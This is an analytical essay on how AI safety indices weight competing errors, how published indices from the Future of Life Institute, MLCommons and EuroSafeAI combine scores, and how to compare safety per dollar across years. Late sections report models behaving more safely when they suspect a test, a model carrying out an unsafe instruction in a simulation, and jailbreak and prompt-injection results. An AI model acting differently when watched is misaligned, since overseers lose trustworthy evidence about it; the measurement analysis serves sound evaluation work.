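Y answers 9 more harmful requests than X and wrongly refuses 3,996 fewer harmless ones. X is better only if one harmful answer is worse than 444 wrong refusals (3,996 divided by 9). Someone who would accept up to 200 wrong refusals to prevent one harmful answer, as in the earlier survey example, should choose Y.

Averaging the two rates ranks X first without an explicit figure for how many wrong refusals count as much as one harmful answer. A one-point improvement on harmful requests prevents one harmful answer, while the same improvement on harmless requests prevents 999 wrong refusals. The average gives both improvements equal credit, so it counts one harmful answer as much as 999 wrong refusals.

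Medicine has a similar formula, the Youden index, which is the share of ill people a test detects plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing the threshold with the highest index weights the two errors according to how common the illness is. If P is the share of people who are ill, missing one of them counts as much as (1 − P)/P false alarms. For the two models, P is 0.001, so the ratio is 999.

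If harmful requests become more or less common, the implied value changes even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad a harmful answer is.

| Harmful requests per 100,000 | X is better if one harmful answer is worse than | Value set by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,444 wrong refusals | 9,999 |
| 100 | 444 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 9 |

Averaging always favours X because it sets the value at 2.25 times the break-even figure. Smits accepts that averaging can make sense in screening for a rare disease, where a false alarm only sends someone to a doctor, but he warns against using it by default. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* likewise calls the choice between false alarms and missed cases a clinical decision rather than a statistical one.

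Changing the formula doesn't help. X also ranks above Y under the geometric mean of success rates, the geometric mean of failure rates and the weakest-link rule, because none of them accounts for how common each kind of request is. A count of all errors does account for this, but it weights a harmful answer the same as a wrong refusal, so Y ranks higher with 1,009 errors to X's 4,996.

How much a wrong refusal harms the user also depends on the product. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model answers it instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95 percent of sessions involve no such switch. If getting the weaker model is a tenth as bad for a user as a refusal, the break-even figure falls from 444 refusals to 44. The person who set the value at 200 should then choose X.

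### Making the trade-offs visible

The simplest remedy is to publish the trade-off rates. Ravallion complained that UNDP's reports had never explicitly discussed theirs. A safety index could state that, for model A, one point of misuse resistance offsets 2.45 points of robustness, or that one harmful answer counts as much as 999 wrong refusals. Readers can judge these statements more easily than a weight of 25 percent. If the formula is a geometric mean, the index should give the rates for both its weakest and strongest models, because the rates can differ greatly between them.

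Publishers can also show how the ranking changes over a range of weights. For example, we can use the arithmetic mean, vary the weight on misuse resistance, and split the rest equally among the other three properties. A comes first if misuse resistance gets less than 31 percent of the weight, B if it gets between 31 and 41 percent, and C if it gets more. A reader who would give it 35 percent can then see that they should rank B first, even though the published ranking, which gives it 25 percent, puts A first.

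Another check is to draw sets of weights at random, with every possible set equally likely. A then beats B in about 66 percent of draws. Many of those sets would be unreasonable, such as one that puts 97 percent of the weight on robustness, so this result doesn't mean there is a 66 percent chance that A is safer.

When no formula fits the scales, Welsch suggests calculating many indices with different formulas and scales and reporting how many show an improvement. This is useful for A, B and C, where the formulas disagree, but it would produce a misleading consensus for X and Y, because several formulas share the same fault.

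A partial ordering ranks one item above another only if it scores higher under every acceptable set of weights. If the arithmetic mean can give each property between 20 and 30 percent of the weight, A and B always score higher than C. A scores higher than B with equal weights, but B scores higher, by 0.789 to 0.786, if robustness and misuse resistance get 30 percent each. The index should therefore place A and B above C without ranking A against B.

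The strictest rule counts a new model as safer only if it improves on at least one property and gets worse on none. Welsch calls the environmental equivalent "ultra-strong sustainability". The rule needs neither weights nor an index, but it often can't rank two models because each is better on some properties. If each of four properties were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all four would move in the same direction only one time in eight. With ten properties, it would be one time in 512.

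For refusals, a range of values may be enough to choose a model. Smits suggests that people need only say which error is more important to avoid, but that isn't enough to choose between X and Y. Someone who considers a harmful answer as bad as 200 wrong refusals and someone who considers it as bad as 1,000 agree on which error is worse, yet they should choose different models. If everyone's figure is between 50 and 300, though, they can all choose Y without agreeing on an exact number.

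## The weights inside published AI safety indices

Several organisations publish a single grade for the safety of an AI company or model. They seldom state how much of one safety property makes up for a loss of another, but we can infer much of this from their methods and results. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies rather than models. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the AILuminate benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, which grades chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard. The *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), from EuroSafeAI, a research group in Zurich, ranks 17 models, mainly by how well they uphold human rights and democracy.

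| | Future of Life Institute | AILuminate | EuroSafeAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Nine companies, on 37 indicators | AI systems, on 12,000 prompts | 17 models, on three sets of tests |
| Scale | Letter grades against fixed standards | Harmful answers compared with a reference system | 0 to 100 |
| Who sets the weights | The Institute and its reviewers | A working group, through the number of prompts | EuroSafeAI |
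| How it combines scores | Average of six domains | All answers pooled | Average of the available scores |
| What readers can't see | Each reviewer's grades and weights | The official prompts and the judging system | A fourth score that the method promises |

### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute sorts its indicators into six domains and sends the evidence to a panel of seven experts. Each expert grades the companies on the domains they know best. The Institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades for each domain. It then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

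Within a domain, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute wanted experts to emphasise whatever they considered most critical, and it acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent. Because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't tell whether two experts disagreed about the facts or about which indicators matter most.

Weighting the domains equally is also a value judgement. Only one domain, Current Harms, focuses on demonstrated safety outcomes. The other five cover mainly what companies plan, do and disclose, so five sixths of the weight goes to practices that may or may not make AI systems safer. Openness probably affects scores more than the weight of its own domain suggests, because the Institute relies mostly on public information and often can't tell whether a company has neglected a safety practice or just not disclosed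 it.

A company can make up for a full grade lost on Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful AI, by gaining a full grade on Information Sharing. The ten indicators for Information Sharing include whether the company filled in the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who opposes such a ban would probably not count an endorsement as evidence of safety.

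Some indicators are collections of tests. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), one of nine indicators under Current Harms, consists of five benchmarks, including one for over-refusal. If every level used equal weights, that benchmark would determine 1/6 × 1/9 × 1/5, or about 0.4 percent, of a company's grade. The total weight on over-refusal is somewhat higher because at least one other indicator covers refusals. Nobody seems to have chosen that weight deliberately.

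### The same companies under other weights

We can test the domain weights because the Institute publishes both the overall scores and the domain grades. The Institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade, so OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 earns a C (2.0) even though it is closer to a C+ (2.3). The domain grades appear to be rounded down too, since their average is below the published overall score for all nine companies. If so, an F can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

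The overall score lets us recover some of the lost precision. Suppose one domain gets half the weight and the other five get a tenth each. The six domain scores add up to six times the published average, so giving each domain a tenth contributes 0.6 times that average. The favoured domain then gets another 0.4:

new score = 0.6 × published score + 0.4 × score in the favoured domain

Meta's published score is 1.32, and its D− in Current Harms corresponds to a score between 0.7 and 1.0. If Current Harms gets half the weight, Meta's score is between 0.792 + 0.28 = 1.07 and 0.792 + 0.40 = 1.19. The table shows the ranges for all nine companies, first with half the weight on Existential Safety and then with half on Current Harms.

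| Company | Published score | Half on Existential Safety | Half on Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.12–2.28 | 2.68–2.80 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.89–2.05 | 2.17–2.29 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.61–1.73 | 2.01–2.13 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.79–1.07 | 1.07–1.19 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.53–0.81 | 1.21–1.33 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.52–0.80 | 1.20–1.32 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.39–0.67 | 0.39–0.67 |
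| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.28–0.56 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.20–0.48 | 0.20–0.48 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the first three places under both sets of weights. Extra weight on Existential Safety gives no firm reason to reorder the others, because all six got an F there and their ranges overlap.

Enough extra weight on Current Harms moves Meta from fourth place to sixth, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whatever exact scores the letter grades represent. Meta falls behind Z.ai once Current Harms has somewhere between 38 and 49 percent of the weight. DeepSeek probably overtakes xAI as well, but the letter grades are too coarse to be sure.

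The weights mattered more in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, less than the usual gap between neighbouring grades. xAI came fourth with 1.17, despite an F in Current Harms. If that domain had counted for half the score, xAI would have scored at most 0.98 and come last, because each of the other seven companies would have scored at least 1.07. The Institute reported in 2026 that xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh, but with half the weight on Current Harms, xAI would have been near the bottom in both editions.

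### Grading systems against each other

AILuminate's official test contains 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards, which range from weapons of mass destruction to medical, legal, financial or electoral advice. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The overall score is the percentage of all answers judged to break those rules.

Pooling the answers gives each hazard a twelfth of the total, although the method doesn't list any weights. MLCommons fixed this share when it told the companies that wrote the prompts to spread them evenly across the hazards. An answer that helps someone make nerve gas therefore counts as much as medical advice without a disclaimer. If MLCommons added another 1,000 prompts about weapons, that hazard's share would rise from 8 to 15 percent, even though weapons would be no more harmful than before.

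Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed also ignore severity. Of the 36 that distinguish severity levels, only 14 justify them with earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The rest rely on the researchers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues also found that 81 percent of the benchmarks test only for risks defined in advance, so any harm that nobody anticipated gets a weight of zero.

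AILuminate turns the percentage into a grade by comparing it with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse score as the reference. A system is graded Very Good if its violation rate is at most half the reference rate, Good if it is up to 1.5 times the reference rate, Fair if it is up to three times, and Poor if it is higher. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute standard, a violation rate of 0.1 percent or less.

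A relative scale sets a different standard for each hazard. The cut-offs in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* imply that the reference gave rule-breaking responses to 24.4 percent of weapons prompts and 11.1 percent of hate prompts. A system with a rate of 20 percent on both would get Good for weapons and Fair for hate. Its weapons grade would be higher only because the small models behind the reference did worse on weapons.

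In the unfinished Chinese version of MLCommons' benchmark, *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, the reference broke the rules on about 60 percent of weapons prompts, so a system could break them on 89 percent and still be rated Good. No system could be rated Poor on weapons or on eight other hazards, because three times the reference's rate is more than 100 percent. These rates may overstate the danger, since Ghosh and colleagues designed the English judging system to miss few harmful answers, even if that meant flagging many harmless ones. This bias partly cancels out because it also affects the reference, but the remaining error can span more than one grade.

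Pooling can also hide a serious weakness. A system that breaks the rules on 60 percent of weapons prompts and 1 percent of all others could have an overall rate of 5.9 percent. If the reference's overall rate were 15 percent, the system would be graded Very Good overall but only Fair on weapons. If weapons counted for half of the score, the system's rate would be 30.5 percent and the reference's 19.3 percent, so the overall grade would fall to Fair.

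AILuminate gives no weight to over-refusal, so a system that refused every request would be rated Excellent. MLCommons forbids developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the tested topics, and can ban those who do. But this rule doesn't help a buyer tell a careful system from an unhelpful one.

The companies being tested also have some influence over the test. The working group is open to anyone and decides by consensus, and its members include employees of Google and Meta, which both had systems in the first results. Companies can also keep their systems out of the results. For the French edition, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results.

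MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the details of the judging system secret because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer. This is a good reason to hide test questions, but not weights. A developer who learned that weapons counted for half of the grade would have a reason to make its model safer on weapons prompts, which is presumably what the publisher would want.

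### Four equal weights, three scores

EuroSafeAI says it gives equal weight to four dimensions: human rights, resistance to political harms such as propaganda, resistance to false accounts of history, and opposition to authoritarianism. But its table omits the historical score, and each model's overall score is the average of the other three, so each counts for a third instead of a quarter. EuroSafeAI labels the data preliminary.

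The gap has odd effects on individual results. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) for DeepSeek V4 Flash gives the historical score as "undefined", the total as "NaN" (not a number) and the rating as Poor. The table gives the same model 71 points and a B. The certificate for another model, GLM-5, gives a historical score of 0 and other scores of 73, 96 and 82. The four scores average 63, a C, but without the zero the average would be 84, an A. The certificate doesn't indicate whether GLM-5 failed the historical test or never took it.

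A real historical score could also change the ranking. Llama 4 Maverick's EuroSafeAI certificate has all four scores, which average 78. Without the historical score of 92, the average would be 73. That five-point difference is almost as large as the gap between third and thirteenth place in the current table.

Changing the weights on the three available scores has a smaller effect. With half the weight on opposition to authoritarianism and a quarter on each of the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores (51 + 96 + 2 × 71)/4, or 72.3. The table shows several models' scores under this weighting and when human rights gets half the weight instead. Each model's rank among all 17 is in brackets.

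| Model | Equal weights | Half on human rights | Half on opposition to authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.7 (1) | 79.0 (1) | 77.5 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.0 (2) | 77.0 (2) | 75.8 (2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7 (3) | 71.5 (3) | 73.8 (3) |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7 (4) | 71.0 (4) | 72.0 (5) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 73.7 (5) | 69.5 (5) | 71.3 (8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 (8) | 67.3 (8) | 72.3 (4) |
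| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 60.3 (17) | 57.8 (17) | 61.0 (17) |

The first two places and the last don't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from eighth to fourth in the last column, although its lead over GPT-5.4 is so small that it could be due to rounding. Grades are less stable than places, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model with an A, drops to a B under both alternatives.

The ranking is fairly stable partly because two of the scores differ little across most models. Eleven of the 17 models score at least 95 on political harms, and all of them score between 62 and 71 on opposition to authoritarianism. Human rights scores range from 48 to 74, so they determine most of the order near the top even with equal weights.

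The human rights score has its own weights. EuroSafeAI's *Research Line* describes 1,152 invented scenarios covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and reports that models accept limits on economic and social rights more readily than on civil and political ones. A test with more scenarios about housing or work would therefore probably give lower scores.

### Why publishers want a single grade

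The Future of Life Institute argues that its index makes companies' scattered promises easier to compare, for both specialists and the public. It also wants outside experts to check companies' claims, and hopes that public comparison will start a "race to the top". Rough weights may be good enough for these purposes. The gap between the top three companies and the rest remained after both of the changes above, so a journalist or employee who criticises a company for being far behind the top three isn't relying on a quirk of the formula.

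Some evidence suggests that companies respond to these indices. In 2025, the Institute recommended that Meta complete its survey and strengthen its safety governance. By the next edition, Meta had completed the survey, published a more detailed safety framework, and risen from sixth place to fourth. Meta may have had other reasons for making these changes, such as new laws in Europe and the United States.

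The same example shows why the score would be a poor numerator for safety per dollar. The Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", including completing its survey. If we divided the score by spending, completing the survey could appear to be some of a company's most productive safety work that year.

MLCommons designed its overall grade for yes-or-no decisions by people without technical training, such as whether to buy a system or allow employees to use it. In February 2026, it announced an assurance programme that will condense benchmark results into a risk label for procurement and corporate governance (MLCommons, 2026). It argues that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 specify procedures but not how to show that a particular model's risks are acceptable. A buyer who must decide quickly may reasonably prefer an imperfect label to 12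 separate percentages.

But a label encourages buyers to treat systems with the same grade as equally safe. In the first English results, from MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the small open model Gemma 2 9B and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet both received a grade of Very Good. The grade covers single prompts from people with little skill at getting around safeguards, so a bank worried about expert attackers would learn little from it.

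### Publishing a profile instead

The alternative to a single index is a profile, which reports each score separately. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose one for robots in *EmbodiedGovBench*, with seven dimensions that include whether a robot uses only the abilities it has permission to use and how quickly a human can take control. They argue that no single number can represent all seven, because a robot can finish its task while breaking the rules or leaving no usable record of what it did.

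A profile of domain grades can show changes that an average hides. Anthropic's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index barely changed between the two editions, from 2.67 to 2.66, but all six of its domain grades did. Four rose, while Risk Assessment fell from B to C+ and Information Sharing from A− to B+. OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03, but its overall grade dropped from C+ to C.

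MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives each system two grades, one for ordinary harmful prompts and one for the same kind of request with a jailbreak added. Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack, and five of those fell from Good to Poor. Averaging the two grades could rank a system that fell from Good to Poor equal to one that was Fair on both, although the system that fell is a much worse choice for anyone who expects attacks.

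The main drawback of a profile is that it can't always rank companies or models. In the 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, each of the bottom five companies had a better letter grade than each of the other four in at least one domain. None of the ten pairs could be ranked without weights, so the published order of those five depended entirely on the weights.

In the 2026 edition, we can rank 31 of the 36 pairs of companies from the letter grades alone, because one company is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. But these rankings can be wrong, since Z.ai has a higher published score than Alibaba Cloud even though Alibaba Cloud has a better letter for governance and the same letter everywhere else. Z.ai must have a higher unrounded score in some other domain.

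A profile also leaves the weighting to readers, who may do it badly. A company can advertise its best grade, and a buyer in a hurry may look only at the first column. A buyer who requires at least a Good on all 12 of AILuminate's hazards turns the profile into a weakest-link index, in which one Fair for defamation rules out a system with excellent results on weapons.

A profile of separate scores still contains hidden weights, because each score is usually an average itself. The Current Harms grade combines benchmark results with watermarking, privacy and military contracts, and readers can't tell how much each contributed. Publishing all 37 indicators separately would solve this, but few people would read them.

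MLCommons allows a compromise between the two approaches. Its standard lets users leave out sexual content or specialised advice where these aren't a hazard for their product. A company that makes a writing tool for adult fiction can exclude sexual content from its score, and the remaining 11 hazards are then weighted equally. Publishers could extend this by letting users set every weight, provided that anyone who quotes the score must also quote the weights.

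## Comparing safety per dollar across years

Economists can compare computers built decades apart because a megabyte is the same quantity in any year, even though its price and usefulness change. Safety scores have no such fixed unit. A model that blocks 95 percent of attacks this year may block only 60 percent next year, even if its developer changes nothing, because attackers have found new methods. Some models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. And as models become more capable, each failure can do more harm.

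### Attackers who learn

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, reports that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good on AILuminate under ordinary use, but that safety fell when testers tried to jailbreak models. The evidence is a trial of 39 text models, whose average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. For five systems that also accept images, the score fell by 25.27 points. The same automatic judge marked the answers with and without attacks, so a change in marking can't explain the difference.

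MLCommons graded three of the 39 text models Very Good without attacks, but none better than Good under attack. The results are anonymous, so readers can't tell how far any particular model fell. MLCommons also used only jailbreaks that were already public, so a developer could train its model against all of them and close the gap between the two grades, while leaving it just as vulnerable to unpublished attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences that do well against fixed attacks can fail almost completely when attackers adapt to them.

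### When models outgrow a test

The simplest way to compare safety across years is to give every model the same test. Yu and colleagues found that 89 percent of safety benchmarks use fixed data. A fixed test works only while models still get some of the questions wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, so the test no longer gave a useful signal. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results and had already introduced a harder replacement, based on long conversations like those it sees in real use. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on both tests for four models. On requests for help with violent wrongdoing, all four scored 100 percent on the old test but between 63.3 and 84.5 percent on the new one. An index based on the old test would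 have shown neither the differences between these models nor any later improvement.

Newer tests also become too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had dropped two prompt-injection tests by September 2026 because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 99.79 percent on one remaining test and 99.99 percent on another. Anthropic added harder tests of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

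Developers can also train their models to pass a fixed test. OpenAI guards against this by taking half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacking model whose prompts it did not use in training.

That set has another bias, because OpenAI told the attacking models to find prompts that beat its earlier models. Suppose two models each fail against 10 percent of attacks, and their failures are unrelated. If we collect only the attacks that beat the first model, it blocks none of them, while the second blocks about 90 percent. The second model looks far safer, although the two are equally robust. Some of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on these jailbreaks may have the same cause. OpenAI partly acknowledges this when it says it expects lower scores for the older models.

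### Joining an old test to a new one

When a test stops being informative, statisticians can run the old and new tests on the same models and use the overlap to join the two series. The gpt-oss model card contains such an overlap. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing.

| Model | Failures on the old test | Failures on the new test | New rate divided by old rate |
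|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7% | 42.7% | 25 |
| o4-mini | 0.9% | 34.2% | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.7% | 34.4% | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 30.8% | Undefined |

Suppose a later model fails on 10 percent of the new test, and we want to convert that rate to the old test's scale. If we use GPT-4o as the link, we divide by 25 and get 0.40 percent. With o4-mini we get 0.26 percent, and with gpt-oss-20b we get 0.49 percent, nearly twice the o4-mini figure. With gpt-oss-120b we can't calculate it.

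The links disagree partly because failures on the old test had become so rare that a few answers could change the ratio. OpenAI introduced its new test only after the old one was nearly useless. It would be better to link the tests while both still distinguish between models, and to average the link over many models.

The linking model also has to stay the same. OpenAI warns in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that its figures for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from those it tested at launch. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the time, one in the ChatGPT app and one in OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI also advises against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change.

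### Chained comparisons and fresh attacks

Another method is to chain yearly comparisons, as national accounts do, by testing each new model only against its predecessor on the best test available at the time. The resulting index can follow a very different trend from the failure rate that people experience.

Suppose attackers improve so quickly that any given model's failure rate doubles every year, while each year's new model fails half as often as its predecessor against the same attacks. In the chained index, failures fall by half each year, or by 87.5 percent over three years. But if the first model fails 10 percent of the time against the attackers active at its release, so does every later model.

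The index measures what safety work achieved against given attackers, and the constant 10 percent measures how well the newest model protects people. A funder who looked only at the second figure might conclude that three years of work had achieved nothing, although the original model would by then have failed 80 percent of the time.

Chaining also compounds errors. If failures fall by 20 percent a year, but each year's test is biased against the older model and shows a 28 percent fall, the index records a fall of 81 percent after five years instead of 67 percent.

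Testers can instead attack every model with the best methods available at the time and report how hard it was to succeed. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Experts can do more in an hour as their skills and tools improve, so hours from different years are not directly comparable. If the experts had become twice as fast between the two tests, the increase at constant skill and tools would have been 80-fold.

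Fresh attacks are harder to train for, but when the attacks change between years, a change in scores can come from the models, the test or both. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared established tests with newly generated prompts and found that most models changed rank, by 2.65 places on average and by as many as seven. Results on two of the established refusal tests correlated fairly well with results on the new prompts, but results on a third had almost no correlation with them.

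FAR.AI numbers the versions of its attack set and keeps some attacks secret, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains. If it ran each old version alongside the new one, readers could separate the effect of stronger defences on scores from the effect of harder attacks. The publisher of a safety index could take the same approach by keeping one hidden test fixed, refreshing another every year, and running last year's models on both. It would need continued access to the exact model versions it first tested.

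### Models that recognise a test

A score can also rise because models get better at recognising tests. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which it showed such signs, compared with 39 percent of the others.

If a model always behaves this way but the share of tests it recognises rises from 10 to 50 percent, its measured rate of unsafe actions falls from 37.5 to 31.5 percent, although it is no safer in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores become optimistic upper bounds when models can detect tests and change their behaviour.

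Tasks that look like tests may be easier to handle safely, though, so suspicion may not be what makes the behaviour safer. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction.

OpenAI checked whether Astra behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. It replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol, and received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

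But a model may not write down all its suspicions. In separate tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, Astra expressed suspicion in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Safer answers and more harm

Even a perfectly linked score measures safety per request, not total harm. Total harm is

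H = N × f × s

where N is the number of harmful requests, f is the share that get a harmful answer, and s is the average harm from each of those failures.

Suppose a model receives 1 million harmful requests a year and fails on 2 percent of them, or 20,000. A year later, its failure rate has halved to 1 percent but use has tripled, so it fails on 30,000 of 3 million requests. The safety work still prevented 30,000 failures, because there would have been 60,000 at the old rate. A measure of safety per dollar should compare spending with the 30,000 failures prevented. The change in total failures, from 20,000 to 30,000, shows whether the public is safer.

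Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time in simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts. But they estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of people harmed, but they suggest that the same improvement would prevent much more harm in Sol than in Sonnet 5.

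The harm from each failure also changes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, which goes well beyond apprentice-level work. The failure rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks fell from 41 percent for Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra, a factor of 4.8. If each successful jailbreak of Astra does more than 4.8 times as much damage as one of Sol, total harm rises even if the number of attempts stays the same.

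Changes in refusal rates can mislead in the other direction. Suppose an old model refuses half of all test prompts and gives harmful answers to 10 percent of the rest, so 5 percent of its responses are harmful. A new model refuses 20 percent and gives harmful answers to 8 percent of the rest, so 6.4 percent of its responses are harmful. The overall harm rate rises even though the new model is less likely to give a harmful answer when it doesn't refuse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors. The paper recommends reading harm scores together with refusal rates.

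### Dividing by spending

Once the scores are linked, safety per dollar can be calculated with one division, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose one project reduces a system's failure rate from 10 to 5 percent for $1 million, and another reduces a different system's failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent for $2 million.

| Gain per $1 million | First project | Second project | First project's advantage |
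|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 0.25 | 20 times |
| Proportional reduction | 50% | 25% | 2 times |

We can't interpret either ratio until we know how failures lead to harm. Percentage points are the right measure if both systems receive the same number of harmful requests and every failure is equally harmful. If each system receives 1 million harmful requests, the first project prevents 50,000 failures at $20 each, and the second prevents 5,000 at $400 each. But if each failure of the second system is 20 times as harmful, the two projects are equally cost-effective.

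The proportional measure is right if the two systems initially cause the same total harm. If both cause $10 million of harm a year, each project prevents $5 million of it, and the first does so for half the price.

The result may reverse if attackers can try more than once. The next table shows the share of attackers who succeed at least once, before and after each project, assuming every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

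| Attempts per attacker | First project | Second project | Better per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 5% | 1% → 0.5% | First, by 20 times |
| 20 | 87.8% → 64.2% | 18.2% → 9.5% | First, by 5.5 times |
| 100 | 99.997% → 99.4% | 63.4% → 39.4% | Second, by 20 times |

The first project is almost worthless against attackers who try 100 times, because nearly all of them still get through. Real attempts aren't independent, so testers should measure success over many attempts instead of calculating it from the success rate of a single attempt. OpenAI does this in one of its jailbreak tests, where a model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

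OpenAI's prompt-injection results show the same problem with real data. On an internal test, the failure rate fell from 3.77 percent for the previous model to 0.21 percent for Astra, a drop of 3.56 percentage points, or a factor of 18. On a test by the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds fell from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra, a drop of 18.5 points, or a factor of 3.2. The proportional gain is larger on the internal test, but the percentage-point gain is larger on Gray Swan's, so the choice of test and scale could change the measured return on the same safety budget severalfold.

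The dollars also need adjusting for some comparisons. Suppose salaries double over a few years, so that $1 million pays for two and a half researchers instead of five. If the same sum still prevents as much harm, safety per dollar hasn't changed, but each researcher achieves twice as much. A funder may care only about safety per dollar, while someone studying research productivity needs to deflate the spending by the cost of researchers and computing.

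### Which spending caused the gain

We also have to decide which costs to count. OpenAI says its work on aligning Astra spans the whole training process, from the choice of data to the grading of answers. Much of the spending on this work also makes the model more useful. Depending on what the company counts, the reported cost of safety could range from its safety team's salaries to the entire cost of training.

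The spending and the test must also cover the same parts of the system. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools for signs of misbehaviour, and says the computing cost is significant. But it runs many of its safety tests without such safeguards, so this spending can't improve the scores on those tests. Dividing those scores by a budget that includes monitoring would understate what the rest of the money achieved.

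Spending in one year can produce safety gains in a later one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment. If a developer spends $10 million in the first year and $2 million in the second, and the whole gain appears in the second year, dividing the gain by the second year's spending alone overstates safety per dollar sixfold. A competitor that copies the published methods may get a similar gain for much less because someone else paid for the research.

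Some of the improvement may have come from greater capability rather than safety work. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that better safeguards come mainly from effort and investment. The speaker reports that jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. This difference supports the argument if the models are about equally capable, but it doesn't show how much safety each extra dollar bought.

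When two safeguards work together, the credit each one gets can depend on which we count first. Suppose safety training and a filter each halve the failure rate, and together reduce it from 10 to 2.5 percent. If we count the training first, it gets credit for 5 percentage points and the filter for 2.5. If we count the filter first, the credit is reversed. The order doesn't matter if we measure proportional reductions, because each safeguard halves the failures that remain.

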